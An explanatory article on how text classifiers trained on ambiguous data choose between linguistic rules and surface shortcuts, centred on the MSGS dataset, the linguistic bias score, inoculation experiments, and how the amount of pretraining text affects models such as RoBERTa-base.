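# Shortcut versus rule learning in text classifiers trained on ambiguous data

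## Training data that fit both a rule and a shortcut

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam, or grammatical and ungrammatical. Developers usually make one by giving a neural network labelled examples and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Sometimes the labels fit both a fact about the text's grammar or meaning and a superficial cue that always accompanies it. Researchers call such training data ambiguous, and over the past two decades they have developed ways to tell which of the two patterns a learner has picked up.

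Suppose every positive training sentence has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while no negative sentence has either feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this case, and its dataset, MSGS, contains twenty pairings of this kind. Each of the two features can be present or absent, which gives four combinations, shown here with sentences adapted from the paper.

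| Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Example | In training? | Label under the "-ing" pattern | Label under the "the" pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The cats who eat mice are purring. | yes, as positive | positive | positive |
| no | no | Cats who are eating mice purr. | yes, as negative | negative | negative |
| yes | no | Cats who eat mice are purring. | no | positive | negative |
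| no | yes | The cats who are eating mice purr. | no | negative | positive |

The rule is to classify by the linguistic feature, here the form of the main verb, and the shortcut is to classify by the surface cue, here the presence of "the". To apply the rule, a classifier has to find the main verb. It cannot just look for any word ending in "-ing", because the negative sentence in the second row contains "eating". Sentences from the last two rows are disambiguating examples, because the rule and the shortcut give them opposite labels. A test set of these sentences shows which one the classifier uses.

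Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) define the set-up formally in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two functions that each map a text *x* to 0 or 1. The training data are ambiguous if every example (*x*, *y*) satisfies *y* = *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*). The test set contains only texts for which *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*), so each of the classifier's answers matches exactly one of the two functions. The share of answers that agree with *h*₁ and the share that agree with *h*₂ therefore add up to 1. On a balanced test set, a share near one half means the classifier has no strong preference.

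These formulas treat *h*₁ and *h*₂ alike, and nothing in the data marks either as the real task. Calling the word "the" a shortcut is therefore a judgement about what the task's designer intended. That judgement is easy here, because detecting "the" doesn't require a neural network. Si and colleagues give a harder case, in which the examples labelled 1 are positive film reviews and those labelled 0 are negative restaurant reviews. The labels could stand for sentiment or topic, and a user could have wanted either.

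### Why ordinary test scores miss the difference

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled examples from the same source as the training data that were not used for training. If the two features always occur together in that source, they also occur together in the held-out examples. Every sentence then falls in the first two rows of the table, and a classifier that applies the rule gets the same perfect score as one that looks for "the". More held-out data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. That requires an out-of-distribution test, whose examples come from a different distribution than the training data. Here, the test needs sentences that have one feature without the other. Ordinary datasets contain overlaps like this by accident, as a test set called HANS later showed in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows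 from another.

Adding sentences from the last two rows to the training set instead would remove this ambiguity but leave countless others. A pattern such as "main verb in '-ing', unless the sentence is longer than any in the training set" would still fit every label. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, illustrate the problem by asking what *f*(4) is if *f*(3) = 6. The answer is 7 if *f* adds three, 8 if it doubles, and 6 if it is constant, and every other number also fits some function. A larger training set rules out more functions, but any finite set leaves infinitely many.

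When training data fit both a rule and a shortcut, something other than the data has to settle which one a classifier learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Mitchell's argument that consistency with the training examples is never enough to choose one generalisation over another. Mitchell called any other ground for choosing a "bias". A learner with no bias could make no prediction about a new example. A mathematical counterpart to this argument is sometimes called a "no free lunch" theorem. As *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* summarises it, no learning algorithm has any net success on unseen examples when averaged over all possible classification problems, with each counted as equally likely. Real problems are not spread so evenly, so a learner can do well if its preferences happen to suit them.

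### Inductive bias, and how pretraining changes it

Inductive bias is the standard term for a learner's preference among decision rules that fit its training data equally well. "Bias" is not a criticism here. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, give the example of a learner that sees a blue triangle and hears it called a "blick", an invented noun. A learner that favours shape will conclude that the word means "triangle", while one that favours colour will conclude that it means "blue object".

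Different kinds of neural networks can learn different patterns from the same ambiguous data. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds on the same four strings, each with a single symbol between two runs of four repeated symbols. The correct output was the middle symbol, which was also the fifth from the left. They then tested the networks on strings of other lengths, repeating the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. The convolutional networks, which process short windows of neighbouring symbols, always output the fifth symbol. Of the transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, 69% always output the middle symbol and none always output the fifth.

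Inductive bias can come from pretraining as well as from architecture. Most text classifiers now start from a network pretrained to predict words in a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a small labelled task. BERT, a widely used model of this type, was pretrained to fill in masked words. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, point out that inductive bias need not be a fixed property of a learner. At the start of fine-tuning, the learner is the pretrained network, and the changes pretraining made to its weights can bias it towards the rule or the shortcut.

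The same is true of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that nearby checkpoints of a single run can generalise in opposite ways. A language model can also serve as a classifier without any fine-tuning, through in-context learning. A user puts labelled examples in the prompt, adds a new text, and takes the label that the model rates most probable. Si and colleagues used sixteen examples per prompt, so few that most tasks can still be interpreted in more than one way.

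### The poverty-of-the-stimulus design

The experimental design comes from an argument in linguistics that predates these models. English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" by moving the auxiliary verb "will" to the front. Two patterns fit this example. One moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark". The main-clause pattern gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", and the first-auxiliary pattern gives the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?". Noam Chomsky claimed that children hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish the two patterns, yet all settle on the main-clause pattern. He concluded that people have an innate preference for rules based on the hierarchical structure of a sentence over rules based on word order. This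 is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and linguists still dispute how little evidence children get from the language they hear.

Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, turned the argument into a laboratory method by deliberately withholding the crucial evidence. He taught 22 students a spoken game in which "k" became "ch" and "g" became "j" before one vowel, then tested them on a vowel that had never followed these consonants in the lesson. Students who had learned the change before the vowel of "cape" extended it to the vowel of "keep" at the same rate. Those who had learned it before the vowel of "keep" made the change about 48% of the time before that vowel, but only 13 or 14% of the time before the vowel of "cape". An experiment like this avoids disputes about children's input because the researcher knows exactly what the learner has and has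 not encountered.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. They left out of training every question whose subject contained a relative clause, because only these questions show whether a network moves the main auxiliary or the first one. Five of the six architectures reproduced over 94% of ordinary test sentences exactly. On the withheld questions, only one showed a strong preference for the main auxiliary, while three others mostly moved the first one. Results also varied with the random starting weights. Most networks of one architecture scored low on the withheld questions, but one was nearly perfect.

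The 2020 study by McCoy and colleagues shows even more clearly how little we can learn from an ordinary test score. Three types of recurrent network, all with the same attention mechanism (a component that lets the network look back at each input word), had a median accuracy of 100% on ordinary test sentences, but they began the withheld questions with the main auxiliary in 64%, 17% and 1% of cases. In a second task, the networks rewrote past-tense sentences in the present, where the verb could agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. Every word-by-word network that had learned the basic task made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had favoured the main auxiliary in the first task. Only a network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. A preference on one task is therefore weak evidence of a general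 bias. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that in transformers trained on question formation, the hierarchical rule emerges after the word-order rule and varies from run to run, and it attributes the preference to the makeup of the training data.

Warstadt and Bowman applied the design to classification with a pretrained model. They fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each of four tasks and counted how many pairs of disambiguating sentences it classified correctly. In the question task, where the classifier had to separate grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones, all 20 runs got over 99% of pairs right by the structural rule. BERT might already have known which questions are grammatical, so another task used an arbitrary category, whether an embedded verb was in the past tense. The median run on that task also got over 99% of pairs right. BERT mostly followed the structural rule on a task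 with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" too, though less consistently.

The fourth task is the interesting one. It concerned words like "any", which need a negation in the right place. The classifiers sorted pairs of the training kind perfectly, yet the median share of disambiguating pairs they got right was close to zero. Nor had they adopted the shortcut that the experimenters had in mind. Six of the 20 runs sorted the test sentences consistently, and they did so by a third pattern, apparently whether the "any"-type word came near the end. (That could equally be a structural pattern, since those words were also in the main clause.)

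Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that a test built around two candidate patterns can show that a classifier's answers agree with one of them, but that some other surface pattern might give the same answers. They estimate the probability of this happening by chance in at least three out of four tasks at about 5%. That estimate assumes that an arbitrary surface pattern is equally likely to label a test pair in any of the four possible ways, which is convenient but hard to check. Their evidence that pretraining supplied the bias is also indirect, because they relied on the 2018 recurrent networks for comparison instead of testing an untrained BERT.

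### Representing a feature and using it

A classifier may follow the shortcut for either of two reasons. The network may contain no usable information about the linguistic feature, for instance because it cannot identify the main verb, or it may contain that information without it affecting the answer. More grammatical knowledge would help only in the first case.

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to identify the main auxiliary from each network's internal encoding of a sentence. The classifiers did well for most architectures, including several that nearly always moved the first auxiliary when forming a question. Those networks had encoded the information the hierarchical rule requires but used something else to form questions. For the architecture that favoured the main auxiliary, the encodings were poor sources of information about word order, such as the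 identity of the fourth word. The researchers suggest that discarding this information may have helped it favour the main auxiliary. In their 2020 study, a word-by-word network learned the hierarchical rule for questions perfectly when the training data unambiguously supported it, so its earlier choice of the first auxiliary did not come from an inability to learn the rule.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues test whether a model can learn a feature before they test whether it favours that feature. They first fine-tune the model on control tasks, in which the labels depend on one feature and there is no competing cue. If a model cannot learn to recognise "-ing" main verbs under those conditions, its reliance on "the" is not evidence of a preference, so they leave such models out of the comparison.

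## Controlled tests with constructed sentences

MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set, pronounced "messages") extends the method from a few ambiguous tasks to twenty. Warstadt and colleagues generated its English sentences by computer, filling templates from a list of over 3,000 words with grammatical labels. Some of the sentences are odd, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes", but generating them this way let the researchers decide exactly which features occur together in training.

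### Nine features and twenty pairings

Each task in MSGS is a yes-or-no classification of single sentences. The labels depend on four linguistic features and five surface features, shown here with the paper's examples.

| Type | Feature | A sentence is positive if | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Absolute position | its first word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
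| Surface | Length | it exceeds a set number of words (here three) | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Lexical content | it contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Relative position | "the" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Orthography | it is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
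| Linguistic | Morphology | it has an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | it has an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | it has the control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | its main verb is in the "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |

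A few lines of code could detect any of the surface features by comparing characters or counting words. Detecting the linguistic features requires some knowledge of English grammar. The control construction is probably the least familiar of these. An example is "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is both the person who is eager and the person who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" differs by only one word, and Sue would still do the sleeping, but "likely" describes the whole event rather than Sue. Linguists call this second pattern raising.

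Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 ambiguous tasks, each with 50,000 sentences. The nine control tasks, one for each feature, have 30,000 sentences each.

### One task in full

The sentences for an ambiguous task come in sets of eight, one for each combination of three properties: whether the linguistic feature is present, whether the surface feature is present, and whether the sentence comes from the training templates or a separate group of new templates. This is a full set for the task that pairs "-ing" main verbs with the word "the".

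| Use | Templates | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Inoculation | training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
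| Inoculation | training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
| Test | new | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | new | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |
| Auxiliary | new | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | yes | yes |
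| Auxiliary | new | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | no | no |

The test sentences are the disambiguating examples. The researchers use the inoculation sentences in separate experiments, which measure how few are needed to turn a classifier away from the shortcut. The auxiliary sentences keep the two features together but use the new templates, so a classifier that has learned either pattern should get them right.

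As with the sentences about cats and mice, every sentence here, in both classes, contains a verb ending in "-ing". Where "the" is missing, another determiner such as "some" or "that" takes its place, so a classifier cannot rely on whether the noun has a determiner. In the training sentences above, "the" comes before the last noun, while in the new templates it comes before "school", in the middle of the sentence. All four new sentences end in "some children", so a classifier that had learned to check the last noun would give them all the same answer.

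The new templates matter most. Warstadt and colleagues cite a finding by Hewitt and Liang that classifiers can score perfectly on arbitrary tasks with random labels if their training and test data come from the same source. With new templates, a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame. In the training sentences above, for example, the main verb is also the first verb. A classifier might therefore learn to check whether the first verb ends in "-ing". In the test sentence about students who "built that school", the first verb is "built", so this classifier would answer "negative", exactly as if it had looked for "the". On test sentences like these two, nobody could tell its answers from those of a classifier using the shortcut. The auxiliary sentences would expose it, because it would get both of them wrong. (The full training set contains several sentence types with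 the clauses in different positions, which should make this particular pattern harder to learn.)

Other tasks needed their own precautions. A classifier could memorize a list of irregular past-tense verbs, so the researchers used different verbs in training and testing. They did the same with the adjectives and with words like "eager" and "likely", but not with the "-ing" verbs. The test may therefore include "-ing" forms from training, but the classifier still has to identify the main verb. In the irregular-verb task, the negative sentences always use a plain plural present such as "meow", because endings such as "-s" or auxiliaries such as "have" would reveal that a verb was in another form. The adjective task includes sentences like "Lincoln was president" so that a single lowercase word after "was" is not always an adjective. In the task on the order of "the" and "a", every sentence contains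 both words, so the presence of either word does not distinguish the classes.

The researchers also made sure that every word stem appears in the pretraining text. Otherwise, a model's failure on an unknown word could be mistaken for a preference. The implausibility of many sentences is unrelated to the labels, so it is less of a concern than it seems.

### The linguistic bias score

Warstadt and colleagues summarise a classifier's answers on the test sentences with the linguistic bias score, or LBS. This is the Matthews correlation between the answers and the labels that the rule would give. Count an answer as correct if it agrees with the rule. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct positive and correct negative answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong positive and wrong negative answers. Then

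LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The score is 1 if every answer follows the rule and −1 if every answer contradicts it. Suppose a test has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, and a classifier gets 100 of each right. Then TP and TN are both 100, and FP and FN are both 400. Each bracket under the square root equals 500, so the denominator is 500 × 500, and

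LBS = (100 × 100 − 400 × 400) / (500 × 500) = −150,000 / 250,000 = −0.6.

This classifier gave the shortcut's answer to 800 of the 1,000 sentences. When the errors are split equally between the two classes, as they are here, the LBS is twice the share of correct answers, minus one.

Scores near the extremes are easier to interpret than scores near 0, because at least three kinds of behaviour produce a score of about 0 on the same 1,000 sentences.

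| What the classifier does | Positives right | Negatives right | LBS | Auxiliary sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | about 250 | about 250 | about 0 | about half |
| Follows the rule on half of each class and the shortcut on the rest | 250 | 250 | 0 | all |
| Always answers "positive" | 500 | 0 | 0 by convention | half |

The formula gives zero divided by zero for a constant answer, which software usually reports as 0. The LBS alone cannot distinguish the three cases. The auxiliary sentences separate the mixture from the other two, since the rule and the shortcut agree on those sentences. Counting the positive answers is enough to identify the constant classifier.

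Averaging over runs can also hide how consistent each classifier is. If five classifiers score 1 and five score −1, the mean is 0, although each is perfectly consistent. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, had a milder version of this problem with ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT that they pretrained on 100 million words. Its average LBS was −0.26 (standard deviation 0.5), compared with −0.42 (standard deviation 0.2) for the model they had built it from. They called the comparison unclear on these figures, though a significance test favoured ELC-BERT. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports the full spread of scores for every task, on the grounds that this gives a better view of a model's behaviour than an average.

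### The exclusion rule

The control tasks use the same score, measured on new templates. If a model fine-tuned at a particular learning rate scores below 0.7 on the control task for a feature, Warstadt and colleagues exclude that combination of model and learning rate from their summary of every ambiguous task involving the feature. A score of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy when errors are spread evenly over the two classes.

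Most models scored nearly perfectly on most controls. The exceptions were the adjective and control-construction tasks, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

The exclusion rule drops weak models from the harder tasks but keeps them in the easier ones, so averages for weak and strong models cover different sets of tasks. Models that pass the threshold can also still differ in ability. A model that gets 85% of the answers right on a linguistic control might try to apply the linguistic rule to every ambiguous test sentence and still score only about 0.7, while a model that looks for "the" can easily reach −1.

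A pass shows that the model can learn to recognise the feature from thousands of labelled sentences. The researchers take it as evidence that the pretrained model already represents the feature, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights too, so the model may have learned the feature at that stage. A pass also gives little idea of how easily the model learned the feature, so two features that both pass may differ a great deal in extractability.

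### What RoBERTa-base chose

RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, was the most heavily pretrained model in the study. The researchers estimated its pretraining text at about 30 billion words, and they pretrained twelve versions on less text for comparison. They fine-tuned every model on each task at three learning rates, with five passes through about 10,000 training sentences. This produced three RoBERTa-base classifiers per feature pair, or sixty in all, before any exclusions.

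The choice depended heavily on the surface feature. When the alternative was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic rule, and it was the only model to do so without disambiguating examples. This result is striking, as Warstadt and colleagues say, because the classifier usually relied on a feature such as the form of the main verb rather than on a perfect and very simple cue.

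Most models, including those with much less pretraining, followed the linguistic rule when the alternative was sentence length. But the models were strongly biased towards title case over the linguistic features, and more weakly towards the presence and order of particular words. In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, even RoBERTa-base needed disambiguating examples before it followed the linguistic rule, though ten in 10,000 were enough.

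Part of the explanation may be that RoBERTa splits sentences into word pieces, using a vocabulary that distinguishes capital letters from lowercase ones. Title case therefore changes many of the pieces in a sentence, while no single piece indicates the sentence's length. The researchers note that some surface features are nontrivial for RoBERTa because it splits words up, but their experiments do not test whether this accounts for the differences.

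They describe RoBERTa-base as the only model with a consistent linguistic bias, but add that it still adopts the surface pattern much of the time. "Consistent" seems too strong, since the results show that RoBERTa-base favours the linguistic rule against some cues and not against others. There are also only three classifiers per pair, and they differ in learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much chance affects the result for any one pair.

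### Reuse in the BabyLM challenge

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) publicly released the data and code for *The Mixed Signals Generalization Set* (MSGS). The largest reuse was in the 2023 BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31 teams submitted 162 models, most trained on 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers waited until two weeks before the results were due to reveal that MSGS would be one of the tests, so that teams could not tune their models to it.

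The competition used a smaller version. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), it kept three linguistic features (main-verb form, adjectives and the control construction) and two surface features (the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a"). That left six ambiguous tasks and five controls. The organisers dropped title case and sentence length, the cues with the most extreme results in 2020. They also removed sentences containing words very rare in the smaller training corpus.

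Most entries favoured the surface features. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, report that most of the models had negative scores and conclude that a model can hardly acquire a linguistic bias from fewer than 100 million words. They also note that later editions of the challenge dropped MSGS.

Published scores from the competition are hard to compare, because different papers average different things. For ELC-BERT with 100 million words of pretraining, the official leaderboard gives 0.47, Charpentier and Samuel give −0.26, and Bazin and colleagues give 0.10. Depending on the score, a reader could conclude that the model prefers the rule, prefers the shortcut, or has no strong preference. The leaderboard score is a plain mean over subtasks, which apparently include the five controls. Five scores close to 1 would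 then raise the average of any model that passes the controls, whatever its preferences. The organisers' OPT-125M baseline, for example, scores 0.13 on the leaderboard but −0.44 in Charpentier and Samuel's figures.

RoBERTa-base, which the organisers tested for comparison, scored 0.24 on the leaderboard measure. By the same arithmetic, if its five controls averaged between 0.9 and 1, its six ambiguous tasks must have averaged between about −0.3 and −0.4, which would be a preference for the shortcut. This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, but they may both be right because the tests differed. Three of the six tasks use the order of "the" and "a", a cue that the models in the original study tended to prefer. The fine-tuning settings also differed, including the competition's default learning rate, which was higher than any of the three used in 2020.

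The leaderboard mean also included models that failed a control task. In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) entered two small models trained on 10 million words. These models and the baselines scored above 0.9 on every control task except the one for the syntactic control construction. Two of the six ambiguous tasks depend on that construction. For models like these, a negative score on those two tasks may mean that the model could not learn the rule, and the original exclusion criterion might have removed that score.

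Similar models could also differ on individual pairs of features. One task in the competition paired adjectives with the word "the", so its test would include sentences like "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". Proskurina and colleagues found that their model Zlata seemed to classify sentences by "the", while the OPT baseline appeared to use the adjective. Both models process text from left to right and behaved much alike on the other tasks.

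Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) later used MSGS outside the competition, in *More Room for Language*, to test the effect of letting a model consult a paraphrase of the text during pretraining. The LBS changed only slightly, from −0.47 to −0.37 for their largest model and by less for the others. A standard BERT model, tested in the same way, averaged −0.10. BERT had followed the structural rule almost perfectly on two of Warstadt and Bowman's four tasks, so its apparent preference depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

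The study by Samuel and colleagues also shows how far the LBS can diverge from a test of grammatical knowledge. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike", in which a model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. BERT got 85.6% of these pairs right, and the study's largest model without paraphrases got 82.9%. These scores differ by less than three points, but the models' average LBS was −0.10 and −0.47 respectively. Bazin and colleagues describe MSGS as "not a syntactic benchmark per se", because a score does not indicate whether a model has learned a particular construction. This is fair, because the ambiguous tasks measure a model's preference rather than its knowledge.

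### How far the results generalise

Each linguistic feature in MSGS stands for a whole area of grammar, but the task that tests it is much narrower. The morphology task contains irregular past-tense verbs and plain present-tense verbs but no regular past-tense verbs, so a classifier that detects the past tense would score 1 without learning anything about irregularity. The control-construction task may have a similar gap. Words like "eager" describe a state of mind and words like "likely" do not, so a classifier could do well by recognising that kind of meaning without analysing the sentence's structure. Using new words in the test would not prevent this. In both tasks, a high score would still show that the classifier had ignored the surface cue, but it would not identify which linguistic pattern it had learned. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that MSGS does not come close to covering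 the relevant features, and they draw no strong conclusions about particular ones.

They also chose the features partly by what their models could learn. Early experiments included several others, which they dropped after the models failed the controls. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog", and only RoBERTa-base could solve its control. Dropping such features makes sense for measuring preference, but an average over MSGS then describes choices among features that are fairly easy to learn. On a real task that depended on antonyms, most of these models would probably take any shortcut available.

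Every score also depends on the pair of features being tested. If a model scores 0.8 when the alternative to the rule is sentence length and −0.8 when it is title case, its average is 0. The same model would look strongly biased towards shortcuts if the length tasks were removed, or towards linguistic rules if the title-case tasks were removed. The selection in MSGS is uneven, because three of the five surface features concern the word "the", and these account for 12 of the 20 tasks. An overall average is useful for comparing models on identical tasks, but it is a poor measure of whether a model prefers rules in general.

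Unlike the training sentences, the test sentences separate the two features, and they also use new templates. A low positive score could therefore mean that a classifier only weakly prefers the rule, or that it prefers the rule but applies it badly to unfamiliar sentences. Scores on the auxiliary sentences and on the unused inoculation sentences, which separate the features without changing the templates, help distinguish these explanations. The original paper reports both sets of scores, but later papers mostly report only an average LBS, which is not enough to tell the explanations apart.

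The artificial text could also bias the results towards the shortcut, because a model may find it harder to identify the main verb in a bizarre sentence than in an ordinary one, while "the" is equally easy to spot in both. The control tasks reduce this concern, since their sentences come from the same generator and most models handled them well. They help less with another difference from ordinary datasets, in which a cue rarely accompanies the label in every example. The inoculation experiments partly address this by adding a few exceptions.

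The surface features are also tied to English. Russian has no articles, for example, so a Russian version would need something other than "the" and "a". Samuel and colleagues caution that their measurements of grammatical knowledge, which include MSGS, might differ in a language with a different structure.

Warstadt and colleagues note that models like RoBERTa-base still adopt surface patterns when trained on ordinary data for natural language inference, despite their overall linguistic bias on MSGS. They suggest that the intended rule in natural language inference combines grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and that a model would need more pretraining to represent and prefer such a rule than to prefer one based on the form of a main verb.

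## How the amount of pretraining text changes the choice

Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS to find out how much pretraining text a model needs before it favours linguistic rules over surface cues. They pretrained twelve models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. For scale, children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate Warstadt and colleagues cite in their BabyLM findings.

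### Thirteen models and 3,471 classifiers

The text for the twelve new models came from English Wikipedia and from books on Smashwords, a self-publishing site, in roughly the same proportions for every amount of text. The researchers pretrained 25 candidate models on each of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million words, and 10 on 1 billion. For each amount, they kept three candidates of the same model size with the lowest perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about missing words. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten words. The models selected after 1 million words were very poor at predicting words, with perplexities between 134 and 153. Perplexity was about 11 after 10 million words, about 5 after 100 million and about 4 after 1 billion.

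The researchers then fine-tuned each of the thirteen models on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the twenty ambiguous tasks. One version contains only ambiguous sentences, and the other three also contain a few disambiguating ones. With three learning rates, this makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 classifiers per model and 13 × 267 = 3,471 in all.

In the control tasks, models pretrained on just 1 million words could learn to identify irregular past-tense verbs and "-ing" main verbs, and those pretrained on 100 million words or more could learn all four linguistic features. Their choices on the fully ambiguous tasks changed only with much more text. Across all twenty tasks, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words clearly favoured the surface cues, and only RoBERTa-base often followed the rule. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent linguistic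 features early in this range and uses most of the additional text to learn "which features matter".

### Inoculation as a finer measure

Inoculation can show which of two classifiers would be easier to turn towards the rule, which the linguistic bias score cannot do if both score close to −1. The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (10, 30 or 100 out of about 10,000) with disambiguating examples labelled by the rule.

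A classifier that uses only the shortcut mislabels sentences where the shortcut and the rule disagree. When these sentences make up 0.1% of the training data, the shortcut still fits 99.9% of the training labels, while the rule fits all of them.

The data are no longer strictly ambiguous between the two patterns, but ten errors in 10,000 put little pressure on a classifier to drop the shortcut. It could also keep the shortcut and memorise the ten exceptions. Memorising them would not help on the test sentences, which come from other templates, so a higher test score means the examples changed the general pattern the classifier applies. The fewer examples this takes, the weaker the model's preference for the shortcut was.

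At every amount of pretraining except the smallest, the researchers found a level of inoculation at which the rule began to overtake the shortcut. They call this change a phase transition.

| Pretraining text | Size of network (adjustable weights) | Choice on fully ambiguous data | Where the rule overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | mostly the shortcut | change still incomplete at 1% (100 examples) |
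| 10 million words | 125 million | mostly the shortcut | between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 examples) |
| 100 million words | 125 million | mostly the shortcut | between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 examples) |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | mostly the shortcut | between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30 examples) |
| about 30 billion words | 125 million | often the rule, often the shortcut | change already under way at 0% |

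This is better evidence of a gradual effect than the fully ambiguous results, in which the first four rows look much the same. The billion-word models used the shortcut by default, but they needed fewer examples to stop using it than the models pretrained on less text. The measure is coarse, though, because it has only three levels of inoculation. Models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words have the same turning point in the table, but one group could have needed 40 examples and the other 90. In the plots for individual pairs of features, Warstadt and colleagues do report higher scores with more pretraining at the same level of inoculation.

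The table shows that, for a model pretrained on 10 million words, no more than 100 labelled sentences were enough for the rule to overtake the shortcut. Using a hundred times more pretraining text without such sentences was not enough. However, someone building a classifier would need to know what the shortcut is to write these sentences, and the researchers knew only because they had put it in the data.

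### Irregular verbs against title case

The differences between models are clearest when irregular past-tense verbs are paired with title case. In training, a sentence like "The Cats Slept" is positive and one like "The cats meow" is negative. The inoculation sentences separate the two features, so "The cats slept" is positive and "The Cats Meow" is negative.

Ten such examples were enough for RoBERTa-base to follow the rule reliably, but models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words did so only with 100 examples, the highest inoculation level. The models pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the rule, although with enough inoculation they stopped relying on title case.

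That last result is odd, because models of this size could learn to recognise irregular verbs in the control task. The reason may be that the inoculated task has fewer informative sentences. In the control task, every training sentence tells the classifier something about verbs. In the inoculated task, title case already accounts for 99% of the labels, so only about 100 sentences push the classifier towards the verb. A weak model may be able to learn the feature from thousands of examples but not from a hundred. In that case, its failure would be partly a failure to learn the rule, and the control task would have overestimated what the model had learned from pretraining.

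The billion-word models also needed more examples here than their overall turning point indicates. That turning point pools results from all twenty tasks, including those with sentence length, a cue the models rarely relied on, and those with title case, the cue they relied on most. A figure like "between 10 and 30 examples" therefore reflects the mix of cues in MSGS, and a developer dealing with one shortcut could need far fewer or far more.

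### What else differed between the models

The nine models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words have the same network size and the same sources of text, so the comparison among them is the cleanest part of the study. The 1-million-word models have a smaller network, with 6 layers instead of 12, because that size gave the best perplexity on so little text. Their failure to complete the change could come from the smaller network as well as the shortage of text.

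The length of training also varied. Under the settings in the paper's appendix, the selected 10-million-word models could process at most 5 to 16 million stretches of text, counting repeats, and the billion-word models at most 32 to 127 million. Training could stop earlier if a model was no longer improving. Models with more text therefore usually had more computation available too.

Repeating a small body of text might have some of the same effect as using a larger one. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) cite a similar result from the developers of T5, another language model. Versions of T5 pretrained on about 500 million words performed about as well on language-understanding tasks as versions pretrained on 34 billion, when all were trained for the same number of steps. If preferences between rules and shortcuts behave in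 the same way, some of the effect that seems to come from the amount of text in MSGS comes from the length of training.

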